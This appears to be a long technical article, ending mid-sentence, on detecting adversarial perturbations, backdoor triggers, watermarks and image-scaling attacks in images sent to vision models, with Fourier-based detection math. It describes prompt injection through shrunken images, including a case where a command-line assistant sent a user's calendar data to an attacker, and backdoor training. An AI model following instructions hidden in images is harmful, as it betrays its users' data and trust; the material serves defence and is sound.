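# Detecting periodic adversarial perturbations and embedded watermarks in images given to vision models

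## Hidden signals in images and how a frequency spectrum shows them

A hidden signal is a pattern in a digital image that people do not notice but a program can read or respond to. Some hidden signals are meant to deceive a vision model (a neural network that takes images as input), and others record where an image came from. A standard way to look for them is to compute the image's frequency spectrum, which represents the image as a sum of waves. This helps more with patterns that repeat at a fixed spacing than with those that do not repeat. Repetition concentrates a pattern's strength in a few waves, so the pattern can stand out in the spectrum even when it is too faint to see in the image.

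### How an image reaches a model

Before an image reaches a vision model, software decodes the file into an array of pixel values, usually three numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel (red, green and blue), and often resizes the array. The model cuts the result into small square patches and turns them into lists of numbers called visual tokens. A vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, processes these tokens together with the words of the question.

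Every step can alter the pixels. *Real World Robustness from Systematic Noise* (2021) describes JPEG decoding as reading the bytes, undoing a variable-length code, putting the stored coefficients back in order, rescaling them, applying an inverse cosine transform and converting the colours. Although this procedure has one result in theory, *SysNoise* (2023) reports that common libraries such as OpenCV, Pillow and FFmpeg produce different pixel values from the same file, partly because some use a faster and less exact version of the transform. A detector should therefore be run on images decoded with the same library used to calibrate it.

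Resizing changes the image more. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes two models with a fixed input size. LLaVA-1.5-13B pads the image to a square, resizes it to 336×336 pixels and produces 24×24 = 576 tokens. InternVL3.5-14B takes 448×448 pixels and merges each 2×2 block of tokens into one, leaving 256. Many models split a larger image into fixed-size tiles, which the image encoder processes separately (*Text-Guided Semantic Image Encoder*, 2025).

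Commercial systems have looser limits, and the rules vary. Anthropic's *Vision* gives a maximum of 2,576 pixels on the long edge and 4,784 patches of 28×28 pixels for the company's recent models, so a 3840×2160 image shrinks to 2576×1449. On models with lower limits, an image can be within the edge limit but still shrink because it needs too many patches. In an example from Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a page scanned at 1075×1520 pixels shrinks to 924×1307 for this reason and then receives blank padding up to 924×1316. Whether an image shrinks can also depend on one parameter in the request. According to OpenAI, a 2048×2048 image sent to GPT-6 Astra shrinks to 1600×1600 at the "high" detail setting, while the default setting keeps the original dimensions unless a side exceeds 65,535 pixels.

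People usually judge the full-size picture, and the interface may show them nothing else, as Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) documents for one deployed product. Transparency can also cause a model to receive a different image from the one a person sees. In *Can You Trust What You See?* (2025), video frames look normal to a viewer but show something else once the model's software removes the transparency channel.

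Preprocessing can also remove differences that a person would see. In *Certified Interface Aliases*, Cakiroglu, Buxton and colleagues (2026) built pairs of images that differ visibly and have opposite correct answers to the same question, but reach the model as bit-identical arrays. This is possible because the resizing step multiplies pixels by whole-number weights and adds them up, so some patterns of pixel changes cancel to exactly zero. Of the 20 preprocessing configurations they screened, 17 allowed such a pair under their construction. No test on the model's version can distinguish the two images. A careful check for hidden signals therefore covers both the original image and the model's version, and the results of any check need to specify which version was examined.

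### The families of hidden signal

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a vision model give a wrong or chosen output. *SpectralDefense* (Harder, Pfreundt and colleagues, 2021) limited three of its attacks to changing each pixel value by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 8 of 255 grey levels. Two of the three changed the classifier's answer on every test image it had previously got right from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Multimodal models often inherit this weakness from their image encoders, according to the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026). Most perturbations are designed for a single image, but a universal perturbation is one pattern that works on most images it is added to. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Through the Lens of Deep Steganography* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues) limited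 its universal perturbations to 10 of 255 levels and fooled five classifiers on 86 to 94 per cent of images.

An image-scaling attack alters an image so that it turns into a different image when the system shrinks it. The attacker needs to know the scaling algorithm and the target size, but nothing about the model.

A backdoor trigger is a pattern that sets off a behaviour trained into a model beforehand. The pattern doesn't set off that behaviour in a model without the training. In *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026), fine-tuning on 3,000 examples teaches a model to produce the phrase "you have been hacked lol" when the trigger appears. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports successful attacks with a square of 20×20 pixels, less than 0.8 per cent of the image, including one filled with barely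 visible noise.

An embedded watermark is an invisible mark in an image that a matching detector can recognise. It is usually meant to identify the image's origin and need not affect what a model answers. A label in the file's metadata could also identify the origin, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI passes metadata to its models, whereas a watermark is part of the pixels. Steganography hides messages on the same principle but carries more data. Zhang and colleagues trained one network to encode a whole picture as a faint pattern and another to recover the picture after the pattern was added to an unrelated photograph.

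### Detection, attribution and robustness

Detection means deciding whether an image carries a hidden signal. Attribution means deciding whether that signal is a watermark, an attack, or a harmless trace of the camera or file format. A model and its preprocessing are robust if the model's answer stays correct despite the signal, whether or not anyone notices it.

Detecting a pattern, identifying its origin and protecting the model from it are separate tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others. A test may find a strong regular pattern in an image without showing where it came from, and if the pattern is a watermark, the model may still answer correctly. A system can also neutralise an attack without detecting it. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (Quiring, Müller and Rieck, 2023) makes this point about scaling algorithms that weight every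 pixel equally. These algorithms prevent the attack, but they do not help an operator find out whether a public image collection contains manipulated files.

### The Fourier transform of an image

The tool that turns pixels into waves is the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform. For one colour channel of N×N pixels, with X(m, n) the value in row m and column n, it is

$$F(l,k)=\sum_{m=0}^{N-1}\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}X(m,n)\,e^{-2\pi i\,(lm+kn)/N}$$

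for l and k from 0 to N−1. Each pair (l, k), or bin, stands for one wave, which completes l cycles from top to bottom and k cycles from left to right. The exponential packs a cosine and a sine into one complex number. To obtain a coefficient, one multiplies the image by the wave, pixel by pixel, and adds up the products. Where the image brightens and darkens in step with the wave, the products accumulate; otherwise they mostly cancel. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, call the operation a change of basis: the coefficients hold the same information as the pixels, and the inverse transform gives the image back.

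Computing the sum directly for a 512×512 image takes about 69 billion multiplications. Because the formula separates into rows and columns, software instead applies a one-dimensional fast Fourier transform to each of the 512 rows and each of the 512 columns, which takes a few million steps.

Every coefficient is a complex number with a magnitude and a phase. The magnitude, √(Re² + Im²), is the strength of the wave, and the phase is an angle that fixes where its crests lie. The picture depends on both. When the University of Edinburgh's teaching page *Fourier Transform* rebuilds a photograph from magnitudes alone, the result is unrecognisable. If a pattern slides sideways by d pixels, wrapping round at the border, the phase at horizontal bin k turns by 2πkd/N but the magnitude stays the same, so a tester can use magnitudes to find a repeating pattern without knowing where it starts. Unless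 phase is mentioned, "spectrum" below means the magnitudes.

Software normally displays the spectrum with F(0,0) in the centre. That coefficient is the sum of all pixel values, which is proportional to the average brightness, and it is so much larger than the rest that the plot needs a logarithmic scale. Slow changes in brightness appear near the centre and fine detail appears further out. Because the pixel values are real numbers, the magnitude is the same at (l, k) and (−l, −k), so each wave appears as two points on opposite sides of the centre.

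The outer edge of the plot marks the highest frequency that a pixel grid can hold. A wave at that frequency alternates between light and dark pixels, so one cycle takes two pixels and the frequency is half a cycle per pixel. In a row of N pixels, it sits at bin N/2. The University of Edinburgh page mistakenly gives F(N−1, N−1) as the highest frequency. The formula gives the same value when l or k increases by N, so bin N−1 is the same as bin −1, which is one of the lowest frequencies.

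When software samples a wave whose frequency is above the limit, the wave appears as a slower one. This is called aliasing. Suppose a program shrinks an image by keeping every fourth pixel in each direction and discarding the rest. A ripple with a period of 5 pixels has a frequency of 0.2 cycles per original pixel, or 0.8 cycles per retained pixel, which is above the limit of one half. The retained samples are identical to those of a wave at 1 − 0.8 = 0.2 cycles per retained pixel, so the small image shows a ripple with a period of 5 pixels, equivalent to 20 pixels in the original. If the original ripple has a period of exactly 4 pixels, every retained pixel falls at the same point in the cycle and the pattern becomes a uniform shift in brightness. An attacker who controls the retained pixels controls the whole small image while changing only one in sixteen of the original pixels. Good resizing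 software blurs the image first to remove waves that the smaller grid cannot represent.

### Why repetition gives peaks

Take a single row of 512 pixels that contains a pattern of period 8, so that pixel n + 8 always equals pixel n. Write each position as n = 8q + r, where r runs from 0 to 7 within one repeat and q counts the 64 repeats. The transform of the row then splits into two factors:

$$F(k)=\left[\sum_{r=0}^{7}x(r)\,e^{-2\pi i\,kr/512}\right]\times\left[\sum_{q=0}^{63}e^{-2\pi i\,kq/64}\right]$$

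The right-hand factor adds 64 arrows of length one. If k is a multiple of 64, they all point the same way and the sum is 64. For any other k, they spread evenly around the circle and the sum is zero. The row therefore has energy only at bins 0, 64, 128, 192, 256, 320, 384 and 448, and the last three mirror the bins at 192, 128 and 64.

This argument holds whatever the eight pixels contain, whether a smooth wave, a single bright dot or random numbers. Their values affect only the left-hand factor, which sets the height of each peak, and some heights may be zero. A pure sine wave of period 8 has peaks only at bins 64 and 448, while a pattern with sharp steps also has peaks at higher multiples of that wave's frequency, called harmonics.

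A pattern with a period of p pixels in a row of N pixels has its first peak at bin N/p, and the other peaks are spaced N/p bins apart. A spacing of 64 bins in a row of 512 pixels therefore implies a period of 8 pixels. When p does not divide N, the peak falls between bins. In the same row, a period of 10 pixels puts the peak at 51.2, so its energy spreads over bins 51, 52 and their neighbours. Resizing changes the period in pixels but not the number of cycles across the image. If an image 2048 pixels wide with a period of 8 pixels is shrunk to 1600 pixels, the period becomes 6.25 pixels and the first peak stays at bin 256.

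In a two-dimensional spectrum, vertical stripes produce peaks along a horizontal line through the centre. The University of Edinburgh page shows this with stripes two pixels wide, which repeat every four pixels. Apart from the centre, their spectrum has just two main points, each halfway to the edge. A grid repeats both across and down, so it produces a lattice of peaks. An 8×8 tile repeated over a 512×512 image can put energy at only 64 of the spectrum's 262,144 points.

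This concentration makes a faint grid detectable. The transform of a sum is the sum of the transforms, so a hidden pattern adds its own coefficients to those of the picture. Suppose a pattern brightens one pixel in each 8×8 tile of a 512×512 image by 4 grey levels, and the background is random noise with a standard deviation of 2 grey levels. The pattern changes 4,096 pixels, and at each lattice point their contributions line up to a magnitude of 4 × 4,096 = 16,384. The noise contributions point in random directions, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of pixels, to a typical magnitude of 2 × 512 = 1,024. The peaks are therefore 16 times as high as the background, although each altered pixel differs from its surroundings by only twice the noise's standard deviation. In a 256×256 image the ratio would be 8.

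### Photographs, noise and related transforms

Random noise in which each pixel is independent of its neighbours has a flat spectrum, meaning that every frequency has the same energy on average. Individual points scatter around that average, but no region of the plot is consistently brighter than another. A photograph's spectrum is bright at the centre and fades outwards, because large areas of sky, wall or skin vary slowly, while edges and texture add finer, weaker waves. Zhang and colleagues describe natural images as concentrated in the low to middle frequencies.

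A grid's peaks are easiest to see towards the edge of the plot, where the photograph contributes little. Near the centre, the photograph's own content can hide them. Analysts usually subtract an estimate of the visible content, such as a smoothed copy of the image, and analyse the residual. The residual can still contain peaks from repeating patterns in the scene, such as brickwork, woven cloth and window blinds, which produce real peaks just as an attack does.

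The discrete cosine transform is closely related to the Fourier transform, but it uses only cosines and yields real numbers instead of magnitude and phase. JPEG applies it to blocks of 8×8 pixels and stores the finest waves coarsely or not at all. Because JPEG compresses each block separately, faint steps can appear at the block borders, every 8 pixels. An unmanipulated JPEG photograph 512 pixels wide may therefore show peaks at multiples of bin 64, the same places as the hidden pattern in the example above. Such a grid is easy to detect, but identifying its source takes more than finding these peaks.

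Autocorrelation shows the same repetition as a distance in pixels. To compute it, one shifts a copy of the image by some distance, multiplies it pixel by pixel with the original and adds up the products. A pattern that repeats every 8 pixels gives high values at shifts of 8, 16 and 24 pixels. Autocorrelation is the inverse Fourier transform of the spectrum's squared magnitudes, so it adds no information to the spectrum, but it gives the period directly.

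### Thresholds and error rates

A detector reduces an image to a score, such as the height of the tallest peak in its frequency spectrum relative to the peak's surroundings, and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the detection rate, which is the share of manipulated or marked images that the detector flags, and the false-positive rate, which is the share of clean images that it flags.

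The noise example shows how sharp this trade-off can be. A 512×512 spectrum has about 131,000 distinct points, not counting mirror images. In pure noise, the chance that any one of them exceeds T times the typical background is about e to the power −T². For T = 3, that is roughly 1 in 8,000, so an average clean image has about 16 points above the threshold. The table shows the trade-off for a detector that flags an image if any point passes the threshold. The hidden grid is weaker than before. It brightens one pixel per 8×8 tile by a single grey level, so its peaks are about 4 times as high as the background.

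| Threshold (multiple of background) | Clean images flagged | Images with the faint grid flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | practically all | practically all |
| 4 | about 1.5% | practically all |
| 5 | a few in a million | about 96% |
| 6 | practically none | about 15% |

These figures assume ideal noise. The residual of a real photograph still contains edges and texture, which produce high peaks far more often than the formula predicts, so the detector's threshold must be measured on clean images like those it will process. Even with a low false-positive rate, many flags can still be false if manipulated images are rare.

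## Searching for a grid of unknown spacing

A blind search looks for a repeating pattern without knowing its period, direction or source. A peak could appear at any frequency, so the search examines them all, and its detection threshold must account for the many chances of a false alarm. Detecting an image-scaling attack doesn't require a blind search because, as Quiring and colleagues show, the scaling ratio fixes the positions of the peaks in advance. Most of the blind-search procedure comes from image forensics, where researchers developed it to detect whether someone had resized part of a photograph.

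### Resampling detectors

Someone who pastes a figure from one photograph into another usually has to resize or rotate it, and the software then computes new pixel values from the old ones, which forensics researchers call resampling. Farid's *A Survey of Image Forgery Detection* illustrates the trace this leaves with a row of pixels that doubles in length. The original pixels stay, and each new pixel is the average of its two neighbours, so a row of 10, 20, 40 becomes 10, 15, 20, 30, 40. This exact relation at every second pixel is unlikely in an unedited photograph. Many other scaling factors leave similar relations at regular intervals.

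Popescu and Farid (2005), in *Exposing digital forgeries by detecting traces of re-sampling*, built a detector on this regularity. It must find which pixels the software interpolated and with what weights. The algorithm estimates the probability that each pixel is predicted by its neighbours, then refits the weights, giving more influence to pixels with higher probabilities, and repeats both steps. If the image was resampled, the map of these per-pixel probabilities is periodic and its Fourier spectrum contains peaks. Popescu and Farid showed that the method worked on uncompressed TIFF files and on JPEG and GIF files with minimal compression.

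Simpler versions followed. *Robust Estimation of Upscaling Factor on Double JPEG Compressed Images* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reports that Matthias Kirchner replaced the repeated fitting with a fast linear predictor and automated the decision by measuring how steeply the map's spectrum rises. *Detection and Localization of Image Forgeries using Resampling Features and Deep Learning* (2017) also computes the map from the residual of a linear filter.

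In 2005 Andrew Gallagher used a more direct method based on the second derivative, which for a row of pixels is the sum of a pixel's two neighbours minus twice the pixel. In the doubled row above, it is 0 at the new pixels and 5 at the original pixel between them. Gallagher averaged this signal over the rows and looked for peaks in a one-dimensional transform of the average. His method doesn't work on rotated or skewed images. Mahdian and Saic removed this limitation in *Blind Authentication Using Periodic Properties of Interpolation* by adding up the magnitudes of the second derivative along 180 directions, one degree apart.

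Mahdian and Saic tested their detector on 40 images of 512×512 pixels. In uncompressed files, it detected all enlargements of 5 per cent or more, 90 per cent of those of 3 per cent, and 35 per cent of those of 1 per cent. It also flagged 12 per cent of the untouched images, mostly because of strong textures. They accept this rate because they consider a missed forgery worse than a false alarm.

An added grid of consistently lighter or darker dots produces a peak in the residual's ordinary spectrum, but resampling does not. Interpolated pixels are no brighter or darker on average than their neighbours, but they vary less, so the regular pattern is in the variance. This pattern produces a peak only after the detector discards the residual's signs, for example by taking absolute values. A blind search should therefore compute one spectrum from the residual and another from its absolute values.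 The second can also expose a grid whose dots are randomly lighter or darker than the picture, because the signs cancel in the ordinary spectrum.

Even a clear peak may not identify the scaling factor. Enlarging an image by a factor of 1.25 produces a periodic pattern at 1/1.25 = 0.8 cycles per pixel, which aliases to 0.2. Enlarging it by a factor of 5 also gives 0.2. Mahdian and Saic note the same ambiguity between factors of 1.5 and 3.

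### Preparing the spectrum

Lu and colleagues observe that most resampling detectors first extract a residual and then decide whether it contains periodic traces. A search for other hidden grids can use the same two steps.

The search starts with the file at its original size. Shrinking an image removes high frequencies, where a grid is easiest to see, and enlarging it adds the interpolation traces just described. A screenshot may have been shrunk or enlarged. The resized version that the model receives needs a separate search, because aliasing may have moved the peaks.

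A pattern may be present in only one colour channel, so the choice of channel matters. Luminance, the usual weighted sum of red, green and blue, gives blue a weight of only 0.114. If the three channels have independent noise of equal strength, a ripple present only in blue, with 2,600 times the background power there, has only about 76 times the background power in luminance. Garcia and de Queiroz, in *Face-Spoofing 2D-Detection Based on Moiré-Pattern Analysis*, use luminance alone, and *Derivation of the Asymptotic Eigenvalue Distribution for Causal 2D-AR Models under Upscaling* (2017) uses the green channel. When the source is unknown, testing red, green, blue and luminance separately is safer. This quadruples the number of tests but raises the threshold only slightly, from 16.4 to 17.8 times the mean power in the example below.

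The next step is to subtract a denoised copy of the image, because the edges and shading of the photograph would otherwise dominate the spectrum. *Reducing Anomaly Detection in Images to Detection in Noise* (2019) argues that the residual left by such a subtraction is much easier to model than an image, because it is unstructured by construction and resembles coloured noise (noise whose strength varies with frequency). However, if the denoiser treats the grid as image content because it repeats, the grid stays in the denoised copy and the subtraction removes it from the residual.

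A simple linear filter carries less of this risk. Subtracting the average of each 3×3 neighbourhood leaves about 20 per cent of the amplitude of a horizontal ripple with a period of 8 pixels. But the subtraction weakens the noise at that frequency by the same factor, so the peak stands out as much as before once the tester divides by the local background.

The residual then needs a taper, a set of weights that fall smoothly from 1 in the middle to 0 at the borders. The Fourier transform treats an image as if it wrapped round, so that the right edge touches the left and the bottom touches the top. Opposite edges rarely match, and the resulting jumps appear as a bright cross through the centre of the spectrum. The cross can hide real peaks or produce false ones along the axes. Garcia and de Queiroz use a Hann taper, which has the shape of one cycle of a cosine, to avoid these border effects.

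Tapering discards part of the signal near the borders. In two dimensions, a Hann taper reduces a peak's power relative to white noise to 44 per cent of its untapered value if the peak falls exactly on a bin. The taper does better when the period doesn't fit the image and the peak falls between bins. A peak halfway between bins in both directions keeps 23 per cent of the untapered on-bin value, compared with 16 per cent without the taper, and far less of its energy leaks into distant bins.

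After the transform, the tester divides the power in each bin by the average power in the surrounding bins. The residual's background power usually varies with frequency, so a single threshold for the raw spectrum would flag ordinary bins where the background is high and miss real peaks where it is low.

The average over the surrounding area must exclude the bin under test. If a 3×3 average includes it, the ratio can never reach 9, however strong the peak, so nothing would pass a threshold of 16.4. The average also needs enough bins. In white noise, a bin exceeds t times the average of L independent neighbours with probability (1 + t/L)^(−L), which is larger than the ideal e^(−t). With t = 16.4 and the 24 neighbours in a 5×5 square, a clean 512×512 image has about 0.5 false peaks on average. With the 440 neighbours in a 21×21 square, it has 0.013, close to the intended 0.01. Much larger areas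 include frequencies with a different background, so the best size depends on how quickly the residual's spectrum changes.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose that the residual is white Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in an N×N image, with no taper. Each Fourier coefficient is a sum of N² random contributions. Its real and imaginary parts are independent Gaussian variables with variance N²σ²/2 each, so the power, Re² + Im², has an exponential distribution with mean N²σ². The chance that one bin exceeds t times the mean is e^(−t). There are about M = N²/2 distinct bins. If α is the acceptable chance of a false alarm per clean image, then

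$$\Pr(\text{any bin exceeds } t \text{ times the mean})\approx M e^{-t},\qquad t=\ln\frac{M}{\alpha}$$

For a 512×512 image, M is 131,072. A false-alarm rate of 1 per cent gives t = ln(13,107,200), or about 16.4. This threshold applies to power, and the equivalent for magnitude is its square root, about 4 times the background.

Now add a cosine that rises and falls by A grey levels and completes a whole number of cycles across the image. Its strength divides equally between two mirror-image bins, each with magnitude AN²/2. Dividing the square of that magnitude by the mean noise power gives

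$$\frac{A^2N^4/4}{N^2\sigma^2}=\frac{A^2N^2}{4\sigma^2}$$

If A is 1 and σ is 5, the ratio is 262,144/100, or about 2,600. This is 160 times the threshold, even though the ripple's amplitude is only a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. Setting the ratio equal to t gives the smallest detectable amplitude, 2σ√t/N, which is about 0.08 grey levels. At that amplitude, noise pushes the peak below the threshold about half the time. Detecting the ripple 95 per cent of the time requires an amplitude of about 0.10 grey levels.

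The same formula shows how much the size of the image matters:

| Image side (pixels) | Power threshold for 1% false alarms | Smallest detectable amplitude (grey levels, σ = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 13.6 | 0.29 |
| 256 | 15.0 | 0.15 |
| 512 | 16.4 | 0.08 |
| 1024 | 17.8 | 0.04 |
| 2048 | 19.2 | 0.02 |

A larger image has more bins in which chance can produce a peak, but this raises the threshold only slowly. The grid's peak grows much faster. Averaging many images that carry the same pattern has a similar benefit.

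An attacker can't necessarily use a ripple this faint. Pixel values are whole numbers, so a program that adds a ripple with an amplitude of 0.08 grey levels to a finished image and rounds the result gets the original image back. The ripple can survive only if the program adds it before the image's first rounding, while noise is still pushing pixels from one grey level to the next. Sensitivity to such small amplitudes is still useful because a stronger pattern may divide its energy among many weak peaks. For example, brightening one pixel in every 8×8 tile by 3 grey levels gives each pair of peaks the strength of a cosine with an amplitude of 0.09 grey levels.

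A pattern that doesn't repeat loses this advantage. The cosine with amplitude 1 has a variance of 0.5, and the noise has a variance of 25. A pattern with the same energy spread evenly over all frequencies therefore raises the average power in each bin by 0.5/25, or 2 per cent. The power in individual bins of clean noise varies by about 100 per cent of its mean, so no bin stands out. An average over the whole spectrum could reveal the increase, but only if the tester knew the noise level to within 2 per cent. Noise levels differ between cameras and exposures, and dividing by the local average removes the increase anyway.

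The value M × e^(−t) is also the average number of false peaks in a clean image, even when neighbouring bins are not independent. *Image Anomalies* (2018) describes a general framework, a contrario detection, that sets thresholds this way. The tester specifies how structureless data would behave, counts the tests and chooses a threshold that keeps the expected number of false alarms below a set limit.

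All these figures assume a white residual and an exact period, but real images can violate both assumptions. The residual may not be white even after local normalisation. If the estimated background is half its true value in 1 per cent of the bins, those bins alone produce false peaks in about 30 per cent of clean 512×512 images at the threshold of 16.4. If the spacing drifts across the image, the repeats no longer line up and the peak spreads.

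The third assumption is that nobody has compressed the image. In Mahdian and Saic's test, saving the images as JPEGs at quality 95 lowered the detection rate for a 3 per cent enlargement from 90 to 57 per cent. Garcia and de Queiroz's detector searches for moiré patterns, the interference patterns that appear when a camera photographs a screen. On uncompressed photographs, it caught every screen image in which the face was more than twice as wide in pixels as it was on the screen. It also flagged none of 50 original portraits, though that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of almost 6 per cent. But on 200 frames of compressed, low-resolution video that showed faked faces, it detected nothing.

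### Testing whether the peaks form a lattice

A peak picker keeps only the highest point in each small neighbourhood and one of each mirror-image pair. Otherwise, one strong wave whose frequency falls between bins would count as several peaks. If the peaks come from a single grid, each can be reached from the centre of the spectrum by taking whole numbers of two fixed steps. For an upright grid, the steps are horizontal and vertical, and their lengths are N divided by the periods. For a tilted grid, the steps are tilted too. To fit a lattice, a program estimates the two steps from a few peaks, counts how many others fall within about half a bin of a predicted point, and tries again with different peaks.

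The positions of the peaks can reveal a grid even when their number does not. If the tester lowers the power threshold to 9 times the mean, a clean 512×512 residual has about 16 chance peaks, give or take 4, so a grid that adds three more would hardly change the count. But a lattice with a period of 8 pixels in both directions has only 30 distinct points, excluding the centre and three points at the highest frequencies. The expected number of chance peaks on those 30 points is 30 × e^(−9), or about 0.004, and the probability of three or more is less than 1 in 100 million.

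The argument is weaker for long periods. With a period of 64 pixels, the lattice has 2,046 distinct points, and three or more chance peaks land on it in about one clean image in 450. A dense enough lattice can fit any set of peaks. *Particle detection and tracking in fluorescence time-lapse imaging* (2015) illustrates the problem with randomly scattered dots. Three of them may lie in a line, but the line doesn't stand out because so many dots can easily form one by chance. The threshold for a lattice must therefore depend on how many points it has and how many other lattices the program has tried.

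Adding up the power at all the lattice points can reveal a grid that has no visible peaks. For example, in noise with a standard deviation of 5, brightening one pixel in every 8×8 tile by a single grey level adds only 2.6 times the mean noise power to each lattice point. A search for individual peaks at the threshold of 16.4 times the mean flags about 2 per cent of such images, and half of those flags are false alarms. The sum over the 30 lattice points is about 30 times the mean in clean noise, with a standard deviation of 5.5, and about 107 times the mean with the grid. If the period is unknown, searching every combination of whole-pixel periods from 2 to 64 in each direction means testing nearly 4,000 lattices. Keeping the overall false-alarm rate at 1 per cent then raises the threshold for the 8×8 lattice to only about 62 times the mean, still well below 107. The gain depends on the grid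 having energy at many lattice points. A pure sine wave has only one pair of peaks, so summing over a whole lattice adds noise and makes the test worse.

JPEG compression makes the fit harder because several sets of peaks may overlap. Mahdian and Saic ignore multiples of one eighth of a cycle per pixel, where JPEG's 8-pixel blocks produce peaks. Their detector therefore missed all the JPEG images scaled by 0.8 or 1.6, because the traces of that scaling fall at the same frequencies. If an image is compressed before it is enlarged, the blocks grow with it and their peaks move. For example, enlarging an image by a factor of 1.25 turns 8-pixel blocks into 10-pixel blocks, with peaks at multiples of 0.1 cycles per pixel. According to Lu and colleagues, Kirchner and Gloe were the first to use such shifted peaks to estimate an image's resizing factor.

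Lu and colleagues examined images that had been compressed, enlarged and compressed again. They derived the positions of more than 20 peaks produced by the enlargement, the two compressions and interactions between them. Depending on the picture, any of these can produce the tallest peak, so their program ignores the fixed JPEG peaks and compares the rest with a table of 17 expected positions for each enlargement factor from 1 to 2.5, in steps of 0.01. It gives taller peaks more weight and passes the six best matches to a second test, which uses the JPEG coefficients. The method assumes that the order of operations is already known. A blind search cannot assume this, but it can use the same table to check whether compression and resizing explain the peaks it has found.

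Another approach looks for correlations between coefficients at different frequencies, which resampling creates by folding copies of an image's spectrum over one another. *Image Resampling Detection via Spectral Correlation with False Alarm Control* suppresses the correlations that come from the image content, then uses an a contrario threshold to decide which of the rest are significant. It reports better results than existing methods on images that keep their original proportions, including JPEG files.

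### Confirming the result

Autocorrelation helps determine the period once the spectrum has shown peaks. Suppose a row of 512 pixels has peaks at bins 128 and 192. A period of 4 pixels explains the peak at 128 but not the one at 192. Both bins are multiples of 64, which implies a period of 8 pixels, and the autocorrelation has its first full-height maximum at a shift of 8. Computing the autocorrelation from the normalised spectrum works best, because smooth shading left in the residual otherwise produces a broad hump that can hide short periods.

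The autocorrelation contains no information beyond the power spectrum, so its agreement with the spectral peaks is not independent evidence. A faint peak can be real even if the autocorrelation has no matching maximum. For the cosine with amplitude 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 5, the autocorrelation at a shift of one full period is about 2 per cent of its value at zero shift. This is 10 times the random variation, so the pattern is easy to see. At an amplitude of 0.08, the autocorrelation at a shift of one period is less than a tenth of the random variation, but the spectrum can still show a peak.

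Testing separate parts of an image can distinguish a grid that covers the whole image from a local texture such as a brick wall. The wall produces peaks only in the parts that contain it, whereas the grid produces them everywhere, with phases that continue from one part to the next. A hidden grid may also cover only part of an image, so a local peak does not prove that the source is harmless. Small windows can locate such a grid, but they are less sensitive. Mahdian and Saic found that 128×128 pixels was the smallest generally acceptable window size for their detector.

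Checking whether a peak found in the whole image also appears in its parts does little to rule out chance. The coefficient for the whole image is the sum of the coefficients for its parts, so a chance peak in the whole tends to come with higher power at the same frequency in each part. A better check is to search one half of the image and then test only the frequency found there in the other half. The noise in the second half did not affect the choice of frequency, and because only one bin is tested, the threshold for a 1 per cent false-alarm rate falls from about 16 times the mean power to 4.6.

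## Testing for a grid of known spacing: image-scaling attacks

The scaling ratio determines where an image-scaling attack's peaks appear in the spectrum, so an operator who knows how a system shrinks images needs to test only a few positions. Most peaks from brickwork or cloth appear at other positions, so the test excludes them.

### Why shrinking reads only some pixels

Scaling software computes each pixel of the small image from a few pixels of the large one. Nearest-neighbour scaling copies one pixel, bilinear scaling averages a 2×2 block, and bicubic scaling averages a 4×4 block. In vulnerable versions, these blocks stay the same size however much the image shrinks. If an image shrinks from 2240 to 224 pixels on each side, each output pixel replaces 100 original pixels, but it depends on only one of them with nearest-neighbour scaling, at most four with bilinear scaling, and at most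 16 with bicubic scaling.

An attacker therefore needs to alter only the pixels that the software reads. These are evenly spaced, at an interval equal to the ratio between the two image sizes, so the alterations form a grid. In 2020, Quiring, Klein and others traced the attack to this unequal treatment of pixels, and Quiring and colleagues based their 2023 detection study on that analysis.

Choosing bilinear or bicubic scaling does not always help. With a ratio of 5, the centre of each output pixel falls exactly on the centre of an original pixel, and the interpolation gives that pixel all the weight. Quiring and colleagues note that at odd whole-number ratios like this one, scaling in OpenCV and TensorFlow behaves like nearest-neighbour scaling whatever the setting.

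*Seeing is Not Believing* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2019) introduced the attack and demonstrated it on web browsers and on image classifiers built with common software frameworks. The attack also caused obvious misclassifications in cloud services from Microsoft Azure, Aliyun, Baidu and Tencent, even though those services did not disclose their scaling algorithm or output size, so keeping these settings secret is a weak defence.

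The hidden picture may replace the whole image or only a small part of it. For example, an attacker can make a small change to add a backdoor trigger to training data. Someone who checks the full-size file sees a normal photograph with the right label, but the model trains on a shrunken version that contains the trigger.

### Attacks on deployed assistants

In August 2025 the security company Trail of Bits showed that the weakness also affects assistants built on language models. In these attacks the shrunken image contains written instructions, which the model may follow as if the user had typed them. In one demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant, and the assistant sent the user's Google Calendar data to an attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The default settings for that connection approved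 every action without asking the user.

Trail of Bits also reports successful attacks on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. These are demonstrations without success rates, so they show that the attack works on such products but not how often.

Trail of Bits' first recommendation is to limit the dimensions of uploads rather than shrink images at all. If a system does transform an image, it should show the user a preview of what the model receives, even in command-line tools and APIs. Text inside an image should never be able to start a sensitive action without the user's explicit confirmation. The company advises against simply looking for the least vulnerable algorithm, although area scaling, which weights all pixels equally, removes the cause of the sampling attack.

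In *Chameleon*, Zeeshan and Satti (2025) describe an attack that repeatedly adjusts the image according to the model's answers. They tested it only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, with 20 images. They report a success rate of 84.5 per cent in the abstract, but 87 and 91 successes in 100 trials for two variants in the results. It is unclear whether this attack leaves a grid. The alteration starts as random noise over the entire image, the attack succeeds about equally often with all three scaling algorithms, and Zeeshan and Satti show no spectra. The alteration is not especially faint, since the average distances they report correspond to a root-mean-square change of 18 to 22 grey levels. They propose comparing the image at several scales as a defence but did not test any detector.

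### Where the peaks appear

Suppose that a system shrinks an image of m×n pixels to m′×n′. Quiring and colleagues predict peaks at

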